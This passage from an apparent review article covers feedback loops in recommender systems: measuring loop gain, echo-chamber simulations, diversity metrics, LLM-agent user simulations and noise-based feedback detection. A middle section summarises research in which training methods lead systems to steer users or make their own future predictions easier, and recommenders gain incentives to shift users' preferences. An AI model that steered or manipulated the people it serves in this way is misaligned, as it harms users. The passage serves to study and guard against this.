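Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. They explain that each deployment reveals the data for only one model, the results are tied to that model's architecture, and the experiments could be expensive or unethical. Most researchers instead take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond.

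Estimating ε itself is also difficult because it covers every possible pair of models, so comparing a few real ones gives only a lower bound. A platform could show that its ε is at least 0.3, but it would need further assumptions to rule out a higher value.

It is more realistic to estimate the local response, which is how the data change when the current model changes slightly. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) does this with finite differences, comparing the data from nearby models without assuming any rule for how people respond. The method is meant to find better models, but the same comparison could be used to estimate a gain. The number of observations needed depends on how close together the models are. With one parameter, outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and two models 0.1 apart, estimating the slope with a standard error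 of 0.05 takes 80,000 observations under each model. YouTube might collect that many easily, but a large ranker has far too many parameters to vary one at a time.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer the most complete statistical method in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They perturb the deployed model and use score matching to estimate how the probability of each kind of data changes with the model's parameters. This estimate and the shape of the loss together give the loop gain near the current model, which is how strongly one model affects the next.

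Sampling error also carries over from one round of training to the next, which ordinary statistical methods don't account for. Each model is fitted to a finite sample, so it is slightly wrong, and deploying it shifts the next sample. In the one-variable case, a share ε of each error passes into the next round, and the variance of the estimate eventually reaches 1/(1 − ε²) times what it would be without the loop. At ε = 0.9 that is about 5.3 times, so a confidence interval that ignored the loop would be less than half as wide as it should be. Gao and colleagues found substantial errors of this kind in their experiments. They tested synthetic data, a simulation based on a study of school students, and a system that routes questions between language models, but not a recommender.

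Their method can also put a confidence region around the stable model. In the preliminary version, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), this step assumes that ε is below m/β. Because that assumption implies the loop is stable, the step can't be used to test for stability.

Other papers avoid the estimate or replace it. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) calls estimating the effect on the distribution "generally infeasible" and studies penalties like the one above instead. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) redefines ε in terms of changes in the model's prediction error, which engineers can calculate. But prediction error can stay the same even when the distribution shifts a lot. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of a click has a mean squared error of 0.25 whether the click rate is 40% or 60%.

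*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that first estimate the whole map and then choose the best model for it, so errors in the estimate carry over to the choice of model. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves, for one family of maps, that some of the resulting error is unavoidable and grows in proportion to the uncertainty about the map.

Existing logs are rarely enough to measure any of this. If one model made every prediction, each prediction is a fixed function of what the model knew about the user. Nobody can tell whether keen viewers clicked because they were keen or because the model predicted they would and ranked the video higher. Separating these causes requires variation in the predictions that doesn't depend on the user, such as random noise added to live predictions.

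In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign yes-or-no predictions at random and test whether outcomes differ between people assigned a yes and people assigned a no. They also derive a formula for how many people the test needs. The formula gives about 4,000 people per group if the click rates are 5% and 6%, and about 370,000 if they are 5% and 5.1%. In practice the test needs more people, because at these sizes it would find the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many people.

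The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If predictions made half the users click more and the other half click less by the same amount, the test would detect no effect. A positive result would establish only that predictions affect outcomes. Whether that effect then influences the next prediction depends on retraining.

### A stable model can be wrong

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor for stable points" because the data at a stable point give no reason to change the model. They mean that the model is in an echo chamber, which can happen even if no user's opinions or tastes change.

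For example, suppose 10% of viewers would click on a knife video and 12% on a cookery video, but an unlucky early sample led the model to predict 8% for the cookery video. The recommender then shows only the knife video. Each new log matches the 10% prediction and has no data on the cookery video, so retraining changes neither prediction. The model is stable and accurate about the video it shows, but it is wrong about which video people prefer.

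Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. With a strongly convex loss, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/m, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This is reassuring for an engineer who wants low prediction error, but it doesn't establish whether users are better off. As the table of click predictions shows, even the optimal model can be accurate partly because of its effect on people.

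### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a model to achieve low risk. Suppose φ is the model now live and θ is a possible replacement. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the new model predicts people as they are now, and improving it is called learning. The bracketed term is the change in risk caused by the new model's effect on the data, and making it negative is called steering.

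In the example with two groups of viewers, replacing the stable model (θ = 0.25) with the optimal one (θ = 0.33) raises the error on the current data from 0.188 to 0.194, so the new model is worse at learning. Once it is live and viewers respond, the error falls to 0.183, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

Ordinary retraining minimises only the first term. It changes people's behaviour as a side effect, but it doesn't select models for that effect. A system that minimised the total would select for it. (A related quantity, performative power, measures how far a firm is able to steer people.)

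### Can steering appear without anyone asking for it?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether training could come to favour steering even though the designers asked only for accurate predictions. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if training doesn't lead the system to that behaviour. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

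In the first of their two very simple tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes less variable in the next round and easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed by ignoring this option. Those trained with population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so it can favour copies that made their own later predictions easier.

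The second test was a game in which cooperating lowers the player's reward now but raises it in the next round. The program's goal was to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led to cooperation, and so did Q-learning, a standard method without a population, in three of five runs. In those runs, the program usually repeated its last action, so it tended to receive the reward for earlier cooperation while cooperating again.

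Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

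A remedy called context swapping moved each copy to a different simulated environment at every step, so no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The news simulation shows that the selection method matters separately from the stated objective. Engineers select in a similar way when they run several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the best engagement. Each version might only predict the next click, but one that made its users easier to please over the month would have an advantage. The simulation can't establish that real recommenders steer people, because the drift in users' interests is built into its rules.

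Later work studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a short planning horizon should in theory prevent a system from steering users, because tastes change too slowly for it to detect the benefit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training for long-term results gives a system a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. The paper proposes estimating such shifts before deployment by training a model of users on past logs and simulating how they would respond to a new recommender. This worked in experiments with simulated users, but a model trained on a real platform's logs would again face the problem of having only one recommender's predictions to learn from.

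The same paper suggests comparing the predicted shift with a "safe" one, such as how users' tastes would have changed without the recommender. But people sometimes want a recommender to change their tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) therefore argues that a system should learn which changes its users would welcome. If a listener asks a music service to get them into jazz, their tastes may change a lot, and ε would count that change the same way as an unwanted one.

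## What do simulations of echo chambers show?

Researchers cannot observe the same platform over the same period both with and without its recommender. Most who want to study the whole feedback loop therefore simulate it, and their simulations share a basic design.

The researchers first create simulated users and items. Some invent both, drawing each user's tastes at random, and others start from real records of purchases or ratings. Next, the researchers write a choice rule for what a user picks from a list. A recommender trains on an initial batch of choices and produces a list for every user. Each simulated user picks from the list according to the rule, and the picks are added to the training data. The recommender then retrains and the cycle repeats, between 20 and 90 times in the main studies below.

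Simulations often run real recommendation algorithms, so they properly compute how data become scores and how scores become lists. They use a choice rule to model how users respond to what they see, and this part of the simulation is only as accurate as that rule.

### Measuring diversity

Suppose a shop sells four products, and two customers, Ann and Ben, each make four purchases before the shop installs a recommender and four afterwards:

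| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 3 coffee, 1 tea | 2 coffee, 2 vitamins |
| Ben buys | 3 vitamins, 1 batteries | 2 coffee, 2 vitamins |
| Individual Gini (average) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Collective Gini | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of counts is. It is 0 when all the counts are equal and close to 1 when one item out of many gets almost everything:

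G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs of items) / (2 × d² × w̄)

Here wᵢ is the number of purchases of item i, d is the number of items and w̄ is the average count. Ann's first counts are 3 and 1, so the differences add up to 4 (2 in each direction), the denominator is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, and G is 0.25. Researchers read a low individual Gini as diverse consumption. The collective Gini uses the same formula on the total sales of every product in the shop, including products nobody bought. The Jaccard index measures how similar two users are by dividing the number of items both have chosen by the number at least one has chosen.

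Ann and Ben each spread their purchases more evenly after the change, yet the shop's sales became more concentrated and the two customers' purchases became identical. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

The individual Gini covers only the products a customer has bought, so it can rise when their shopping becomes more varied. Somebody who has bought coffee ten times and nothing else has a Gini of 0. If they then buy five other products once each, it rises to 0.5.

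### Simulations with fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item they hadn't picked before. The choice rule multiplied how much the user expected to like an item by its rank to the power −0.8. To prefer the second-ranked item to the top one, a user had to expect to like it 1.7 times as much. For the tenth-ranked item, the figure was 6.3 times.

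Chaney and colleagues tested whether the feedback loop makes people behave more alike than their tastes warrant. They paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar, computed the Jaccard index of the two users' choices, and compared it with the same pair's index under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained each recommender only once, a little extra similarity appeared and then faded. When they retrained at every step, the extra similarity kept growing under every recommender except one that ranked items at random, and users didn't like their choices any better. The users who got the least out of their choices generally had the most extra similarity.

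Comparing one round of training with many is a good way to test the effect of retraining, because it removes only retraining from the feedback loop. But the version trained once had 50 steps of start-up data and 50 steps of recommendations, while the version trained repeatedly had 10 and 90, so retraining may not explain the whole difference between their results.

The result also depends on how users are paired. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes rebuilding this simulation as part of developing a shared simulation tool, *T-RECS* (2021). The rebuild took months, even though the original paper was detailed. The rebuilt version at first paired users by their true tastes, which differed from the original code by one line among hundreds. With that line, two of the standard recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did, but with the original line,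 every recommender made them more alike.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Users paired by the recommender's own representation tend to receive the same items because the recommender treats them alike. If users are instead paired by their true tastes, they should receive the same items, and the ideal recommender ensures that they do. The original paper's second measure paired users at random, and they were still more similar than under the ideal recommender. The objection doesn't apply to that measure, so the broad claim is better supported than the claim about like-minded neighbours.

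Winecoff and colleagues found similar confusion across the literature. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, "narrowing" means a change in one user over time, while Chaney and colleagues compare users with one another. A simulation by Aridor and colleagues measured both. Individual users narrowed without recommendations. Recommendations prevented this but also made users more alike. The example of Ann and Ben shows how both can happen at once.

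In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings and simulated users picking films from their recommendation lists, with higher-ranked films more likely to be picked. They then added each pick to the user's profile with an estimated rating. Under all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the lists covered less of the catalogue.

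The paper gives a short argument for why this should happen. Let P be the average popularity of the films in N existing ratings. If users add K ratings of recommended films, whose average popularity is higher by θ, the new average is

P + θ × K/(N + K)

Mansoury and colleagues conclude that recommendations must become more popular in every round. That follows only if the gap θ doesn't shrink faster than the average rises. The gap could shrink if, for instance, users have already seen most of the popular films. The formula is more useful for showing how old data weaken the feedback loop. If each of the 6,040 users adds one rating to the original million, the average moves by only 0.6% of the gap.

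Mansoury and colleagues also tracked the mix of genres in each profile with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. For a user who starts with half comedy and half drama, the divergence is 0.02 if the profile moves to 60/40 and 0.22 if it moves to 80/20. Profiles drifted away from their starting mix under every algorithm, and women's drifted further than men's. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, and the women's profiles moved towards the mix of the whole population. The researchers note that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Their simulation, like the one with 100 invented users, models only the data route.

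### Do individuals become more or less diverse?

Two recent papers from the same group seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping, based on the records of 2,191 Amazon customers. The simulated customers bought on the same days and in the same quantities as the real ones, but the simulation determined what they bought. The items were product categories, such as vitamins, so switching brands of coffee wouldn't count as diversity.

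For each purchase, the customer picked from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chose independently from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and random unfamiliar items (20%). Seven recommenders retrained monthly for 24 months, at six adoption rates from 0 to 1. Two of them, both neural networks, came out at opposite extremes:

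| Change between η = 0 and η = 1 | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual Gini | −11% | −35% |
| Collective Gini | +28% | Little change |
| Average similarity between users | +110% | −33% |

At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Its customers spread their purchases more evenly, but over the same 20 categories, as Ann and Ben did with two. Sales in all other categories stopped. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the initial tests, raised sales across the whole range, but niche categories sold more to their existing buyers and gained hardly any new ones. The least active tenth of customers barely changed under either system.

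Most of the other recommenders also made individuals' purchases more even and overall demand more concentrated. According to the paper, Lee and Hosanagar found the same combination in a field experiment at an online retailer, which gives some outside support for the direction of the effect.

In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders on the Amazon data and on the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. When they compared final outcomes across adoption rates, recommendations again seemed to make individuals' choices more diverse, strongly for music and only mildly for shopping. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users through the 24 months, the individual Gini kept rising in both datasets, at every rate. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity was illusory.

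The two findings are compatible. Suppose the average Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 with an adoption rate of 0.8. At the end, users who follow recommendations are more diverse than users who don't, but less diverse than they were at the start. This is roughly the pattern in the 2026 paper, where the adoption rate sets the starting level and the curves then rise similarly.

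"Illusory" is too strong, though. A recommender's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, which the comparison with η = 0 measures. If individual diversity falls just as fast when nobody follows a recommendation, something other than the recommender must be causing at least part of the fall.

The choice rule is one possible explanation. Even at η = 0, simulated customers choose mainly from popular items and past favourites, and the simulation updates both lists every month, so purchases influence later ones even without a recommender.

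The individual Gini can also rise because of how it is measured. It appears to cover each user's whole history, which gets longer every month. A shopper with fixed habits might always pick coffee with probability ½ and each of five other products with probability ⅒. After two purchases, the shopper's Gini is 0, whatever they bought. After thousands, it is about 0.33, only because more purchases are counted. Similarity between users can rise for the same reason, since two people who pick at random from a catalogue will overlap more as their histories grow. Their Jaccard index is about 0.05 when each has picked a tenth of the catalogue and about 0.33 when each has picked half.

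The results for concentration are more informative because the curves' slopes differ by adoption rate. On the Amazon data, concentration initially rose faster when adoption was higher. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the final collective Gini was 0.71 at η = 0 and 0.95 at η = 1. Coffee, the best-selling item in one comparison, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets lost 86% of their sales. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm.

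Even this concentration of demand may owe little to repeated retraining. Before the simulation began, SpectralCF's test recommendations covered only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25. The other two recommenders that concentrated demand most covered 4% and 7%, and the remaining five covered at least 39%. A system that recommends only 25 items will concentrate sales on them whether or not it retrains. Separating the effect of retraining from that of narrow initial coverage would require a version of each recommender that trains once and then stays fixed, as in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

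### The adoption rate is an assumption

Barlacchi and colleagues include the adoption rate to control how strongly recommendations influence users. The rate is therefore an input, and it strongly affects the loop gain.

Let x be coffee's share of purchases in the current training data, and a its share of the purchases that customers make independently. Suppose that coffee gets a share hx of the purchases made from recommendations, where h is above 1 if the recommender exaggerates what is already popular. Then

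next x = (1 − η)a + ηh × current x

and the gain g is ηh, much as in Khritankov's house-price simulation. If a is 10% and h is 1.2, coffee's share settles as follows:

| Adoption rate η | Gain g | Coffee's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 50% |

The recommender and the customers' tastes are the same in every row. The loop can be barely noticeable or overwhelming, depending on the adoption rate the researcher chooses. Running a simulation at several adoption rates makes this dependence visible, but it can't show which row describes Amazon.

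Older simulations make the same assumption less explicitly. In the MovieLens simulation, users found films only through recommendations, which amounts to full adoption. In the simulation with 100 invented users, the exponent of −0.8 sets how strongly recommendations influence users' choices. Chaney and colleagues chose it to match published click rates and say their results held for other values, but that claim concerns the direction of the effects, and their size would still depend on the exponent.

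The strength of the loop also depends on the training window. The 2025 framework trains on the most recent four months, so within about half a year at full adoption, the recommender is learning only from purchases it recommended. The 2026 version keeps the original real data in the training set throughout, which should weaken the loop. The 2025 paper leaves the effect of retraining frequency to future work.

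A platform could easily count the share of purchases that come from recommendations and use it as the adoption rate in a simulation. But some of those customers would have bought the same thing anyway, so that share would overstate how much recommendations changed what people bought. To find the right rate, the platform would have to know what people would have chosen without recommendations, which is most of the original measurement problem.

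### When opinions change

A simulation of an echo chamber in the strict sense must include the user route, in which exposure changes people's opinions. Models of opinion dynamics usually represent each person's opinion as a number, with a rule for how contact changes it. Under one common rule, bounded confidence, people move to the average of all opinions within a certain distance of their own and ignore the rest.

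Suppose a model has four people with opinions of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If they listen to anyone within 0.35, the first two settle at 0.15 and the last two at 0.85. If they listen to anyone within 0.5, all four agree on 0.5 after four rounds. A feed that hid every opinion more than 0.35 away would split them into two camps even if they were willing to listen to anyone within 0.5. This depends on the model's assumption that people move towards whatever they see, and a rule in which some people recoil from opposing views would give a different result.

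An opinion model can show that a recommender is capable of producing two camps, but two camps on a real platform could have another cause. The same limit applies to the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model of segregated neighbourhoods, from the early 1970s. It showed that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to segregate a whole city, but not that this was why real cities were segregated. Critics objected that it left out racist institutions and lending practices.

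### Language models as users

Since 2023, researchers have replaced the hand-written rules with language models. Each simulated person, or agent, is a language model that is given a description of someone's background and personality and chooses what to post or share. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) put such agents on a very simple platform where they could post, repost and follow one another. The agents mostly followed others like themselves, a small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. The paper also tested six remedies, including hiding engagement figures and promoting posts that bridge political divides.

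The echo chambers in this simulation are patterns in who follows whom. If echo chambers can form through following, finding one on a real platform is weak evidence that its recommender has a strong feedback loop.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares possible platform changes using agents before anyone tests them on people, because field studies are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. But the agents are only useful if they respond to a feed as people would, and few studies have checked this properly.

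*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations of this kind. Fourteen relied at least partly on people or other language models to judge whether the agents' behaviour was convincing. Others checked whether the simulation reproduced a familiar pattern, such as echo chambers. Both are weak tests, since a conversation can sound natural when the agents are far too easy to influence, and many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

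One of the better-checked simulations tested whether agents follow an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment, as people are known to do. The agents did, but more strongly than people. This makes the simulation a poor basis for estimating a loop gain, which requires the size of the effect as well as its direction.

Language models also introduce a problem that hand-written rules don't have. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the published version of the review, warns that agents may reproduce echo chambers because their training data includes studies describing them. The agents also tend to exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they represent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites evidence that agents drift towards an "average persona". This would be especially damaging in a study of whether a recommender makes users more alike, since the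 agents would be too similar before it recommended anything.

Some newer work compares agents with records of real users. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulates a technology forum on the site Voat, using links that the forum's real members had shared. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), which says the field faces a "validation crisis", tests whether a model can predict particular users' comments. These are better tests than asking whether a conversation looks plausible, but they don't establish that an agent would change its behaviour by the right amount if the feed changed. That would require data in which a real feed changed.

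### Testing a method on a known answer

Simulations are more useful for measurement when researchers use them to run tests with a known correct answer. In *Emergent instabilities in algorithmic feedback loops*, simulated users choose according to a "teacher" model, and a "student" recommender is trained on their choices. The researchers wrote the teacher, so they know what the student should learn.

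The same approach works for the loop gain, g. A researcher can run a simulation twice with identical random draws, raise one score by a small amount in the second run, and compare the next cycle's scores. The difference divided by the size of the increase is g. Any method for estimating g from a platform's logs should recover that value from the first run alone. A method that fails this test shouldn't be used on YouTube, but passing doesn't guarantee that it works there, because real users may violate assumptions that hold in the simulation.

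The simulations also suggest which patterns such a method should handle. Concentration on popular items is the most consistent effect, but recommenders trained on the same data can push similarity between users in opposite directions, so a method designed only for positive feedback would miss some loops. In the 2026 simulations, concentration rose quickly and then levelled off. A gain below 1 would produce that pattern, but the Gini coefficient used to measure concentration can't exceed 1, so it would have to level off even if the gain were above 1.

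Some plausible methods fail even in the one-variable loop. Suppose an analyst regresses next month's scores on this month's across a large group of users. Each user's score settles at a/(1 − g), where a varies with the user's tastes. Once the scores have settled, next month's score equals this month's for everyone, so the analyst finds a slope of exactly 1 whether the true gain is 0.1 or 0.9. The mistake would be obvious in a simulation, where the true gain is known, but in a platform's own logs the slope would look like evidence that the loop is close to growing without limit.

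## Can loop strength be measured by adding noise to live predictions?

Regressing next month's scores on this month's doesn't isolate the feedback loop's effect, because a user's tastes affect both. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues avoid this problem in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014) by adding a small random number to each prediction before the rest of the system uses it. The number is unrelated to anyone's tastes, so if the next predictions are higher wherever the number was higher, the feedback loop must have caused the difference.

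Suppose a recommender gives 2,000 viewers the same score, 2.0, for knife videos. Before using the scores, it raises them to 2.1 for a random half of the viewers and lowers them to 1.9 for the rest. One cycle later, its new predicted scores average 2.06 and 1.94 for the two halves. The difference has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.12, so the loop gain g is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. This gain covers the whole cycle, from one prediction to the next, so nobody has to measure the steps in between.

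### Defining feedback

The method came from a concern on the search-ads team at the researchers' company. Their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper, describes a classifier that predicted whether a search query and an ad had a property called "shoppiness", and other teams wanted to use its predictions. In the reply's example, human raters label 100,000 query-ad pairs once, and engineers train the classifier on those labels, with the ad's click rate as one of the inputs. Another engineer then adds seller ratings to every ad that the classifier marks as shoppy. The ratings attract clicks, which make the ads look shoppier to the classifier, and borderline ads move away from its cutoff. Concern about such loops had already delayed some collaborations between teams.

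Engineers could switch off each feedback route in a small experiment if they knew every route, but in a large company nobody does. Switching off the classifier itself may not work either, because other software depends on its predictions.

Wager and colleagues define feedback by comparing two things that could happen. Let next[y] be the prediction that the model would make in the next period if it published y now, where publishing means passing the prediction to whatever software acts on it. Let next[∅] be the prediction it would make if it had never published anything. Then

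feedback = next[current prediction] − next[∅]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same case. Randomisation solves this problem, as it does in medical trials, where a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

To make the estimation manageable, the paper assumes that next[y] = next[∅] + f(y), so the feedback depends only on the published prediction. In the simplest case f(y) = g × y, where g is the gain in the one-variable loop. (The paper writes it as β.)

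### The estimate and its error

The system publishes y + ν, where ν is random noise with standard deviation σ. The next prediction is then g × ν higher than it would have been without the noise. Because ν is independent of everything else, an ordinary regression of the next prediction on the noise recovers g:

estimated g = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

standard error = s / (σ × √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the next predictions and n is the number of cases. With σ = 0.1, n = 50,000 and s = 1, the standard error is about 0.045. Doubling the noise or quadrupling the number of cases would halve it. The authors kept the method simple deliberately, telling the reviewers that their managers would not have trusted an untested algorithm on live servers and that framing the method as linear regression helped to persuade the managers.

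Most of the error comes from differences between cases that are unrelated to the noise, since someone with a high score this month will probably have a high score next month too. Wager and colleagues therefore estimate the average next prediction at each level of the current one, μ(y), and subtract it. Only the remaining spread then adds to the error. If that spread is 0.3 instead of 1, the standard error falls to about 0.013, and 4,500 cases would give the precision that previously took 50,000.

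The subtraction doesn't bias the estimate, because the noise is independent of the raw prediction. The analyst has to use the raw prediction because the published one already contains the noise, and an average based on it would absorb part of the effect.

The extra precision matters most for strong loops, because the multiplier 1/(1 − g) rises so steeply. With 50,000 cases and noise of 0.1, the 95% ranges for the multiplier are:

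| Unexplained spread | Standard error of g | Multiplier if estimated g is 0.3 | Multiplier if estimated g is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 5 to 81 |
| 0.3 | 0.013 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 8 to 14 |

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 50,000 cases come from 5,000 viewers with ten videos each, scores from the same viewer will tend to be correlated, and the true error could be much larger.

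### When feedback isn't proportional to the score

The rule about seller ratings does nothing below a threshold and has its full effect just above it, so a straight line describes it badly. If an analyst could observe the same case with and without noise, the difference between the next predictions would be f(y + ν) − f(y). Wager and colleagues use μ(y), the average next prediction with noise included, as a substitute for the missing observation:

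next prediction − μ(y) = f(y + ν) − (average of f(y + ν) over the noise) + random error

The subtraction removes any trend that would have happened without feedback. The analyst then writes f as a weighted sum of standard curves, plus a jump wherever one is expected, and estimates the weights with ordinary regression. Since the method uses only differences in f, it can't determine the overall level of feedback, and the paper arbitrarily sets the average to zero. This choice doesn't affect g, the slope of f.

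The average gain is hard to interpret when feedback jumps at a threshold. Suppose that predictions vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that publishing anything above 0 raises the next prediction by 0.5. The engineers add noise of either +0.1 or −0.1, a form that Wager and colleagues suggest when the harm from noise depends on the largest change. The noise can push a prediction across the threshold in only about 8% of cases. The gain is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, in those cases and zero in the rest, so the average is 0.2. Even where the gain is 2.5, predictions don't keep growing, because the boost never exceeds 0.5. Rankings contain many such thresholds, so a recommender's average gain might describe hardly any individual case.

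In an appendix, Wager and colleagues test the method on six simulated shapes of feedback, including one with only a jump and one with no feedback at all. Each simulation used 100,000 pairs of old and new predictions, natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. The estimates followed the true curves closely, except at high predicted probabilities, where there were few cases.

### What the pilot tested

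The paper's abstract describes a pilot study using a system deployed in a search engine. The abstract of an earlier version, *Feedback Detection for Live Statistical Predictors* (2013), goes further, describing an application to a model in current use. The classifier and its logs were real, but the researchers themselves added the feedback to the logs.

They wrote about half a dozen rules. Each rule raised one of the classifier's inputs by a random amount in the next period if that input was already high and the published prediction was above zero. They used half of roughly 100,000 data points to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate five periods, with added noise of 0.1. The method recovered the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly.

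This was a fairly demanding test, because the rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. The researchers compared their estimate with the best additive approximation to the true feedback, which they could calculate only because they knew what every prediction would have been without the rules. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the estimator works on realistic data, but it does not estimate g for the search engine. The average feedback was well within the classifier's noise, and its size depends on the rules the researchers wrote.

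One reviewer complained that the paper gave the size of the added noise but not of the natural noise, so readers couldn't tell whether 0.1 was a slight disturbance or a severe one. The researchers replied that the company would not let them describe the pilot in more detail, because spammers could exploit the information. In the pilot, the usual error bars were too narrow when the additive assumption failed, so the researchers calculated them by resampling the data instead, although they drew only ten resamples. For a real system, the standard errors in the table above could be too small for the same reason.

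### How much noise is worth adding?

Adding noise makes the published predictions less accurate, so it is worthwhile only if correcting for the feedback reduces the total error. Ignoring the feedback adds g² times the average squared prediction to the squared error. Estimating g and correcting for it instead adds the variance of the estimate times the same average, plus σ² for the noise. With an average squared prediction of 1 and the first standard error above, ignoring the feedback at g = 0.3 adds 0.09, while correcting for it adds 0.012. At g = 0.1, ignoring it adds only 0.010, so the correction isn't worthwhile.

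In *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015) simulated a year of such corrections for a model that made 100,000 predictions a week without retraining. The feedback slope was 0.3. Noise of 0.1 left the early predictions about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and noise of 1.3 made them worse from the start. Noise of about 0.7 worked best, when the outcome's own random variation was 1. Wager and colleagues had suggested that engineers could run their method without disturbing the system much, but noise of 0.7 is hard to call a small disturbance. An engineer who only wanted to measure g could stop adding noise afterwards.

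### Later use and later methods

There seems to be no public report, as of October 2026, of anyone using this method to measure the loop in a live recommender, though a company could easily do so without publishing. The closest thing is a post on an unofficial Google data-science blog by a group that includes two of the original authors. *Causality in machine learning* (Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues, 2017) discusses adding noise to the quality scores that a news site uses to choose which stories to recommend. The alternative is to randomise the decisions directly, for example by sometimes withholding a story the system would have recommended.

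Adding noise to the scores produces more realistic variations, but one change can alter several decisions at once, which makes the data harder to interpret. The group often randomised in the simpler way and checked the results against a more realistic method, and the two agreed well. They wanted to predict what users would do under decisions the system hadn't made, and they didn't estimate loop strength.

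Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study how a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, which is only part of the loop. They point out that a sequence of predictions can't reveal this effect by itself, but randomness in the predictions can. A firm might refuse to randomise, they note, for reasons including harm to users and a less valuable service. They also look for ways to measure the effect without randomness. When a prediction is yes or no, for instance, an analyst can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. To draw conclusions about people far from the cut-off, the analyst has to assume that the prediction's effect adds to the effects of the person's own traits. Their experiments used census data with simulated effects.

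Gower-Winter and Krempl, whose method assigns whole predictions at random, applied it to real recommendation logs from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page, and the researchers treated position as the prediction. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was still negligible, and tests on random samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. This test measures the link from exposure to response, and page position is a rather distant stand-in for a prediction.

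### Fixed weights and shared weights

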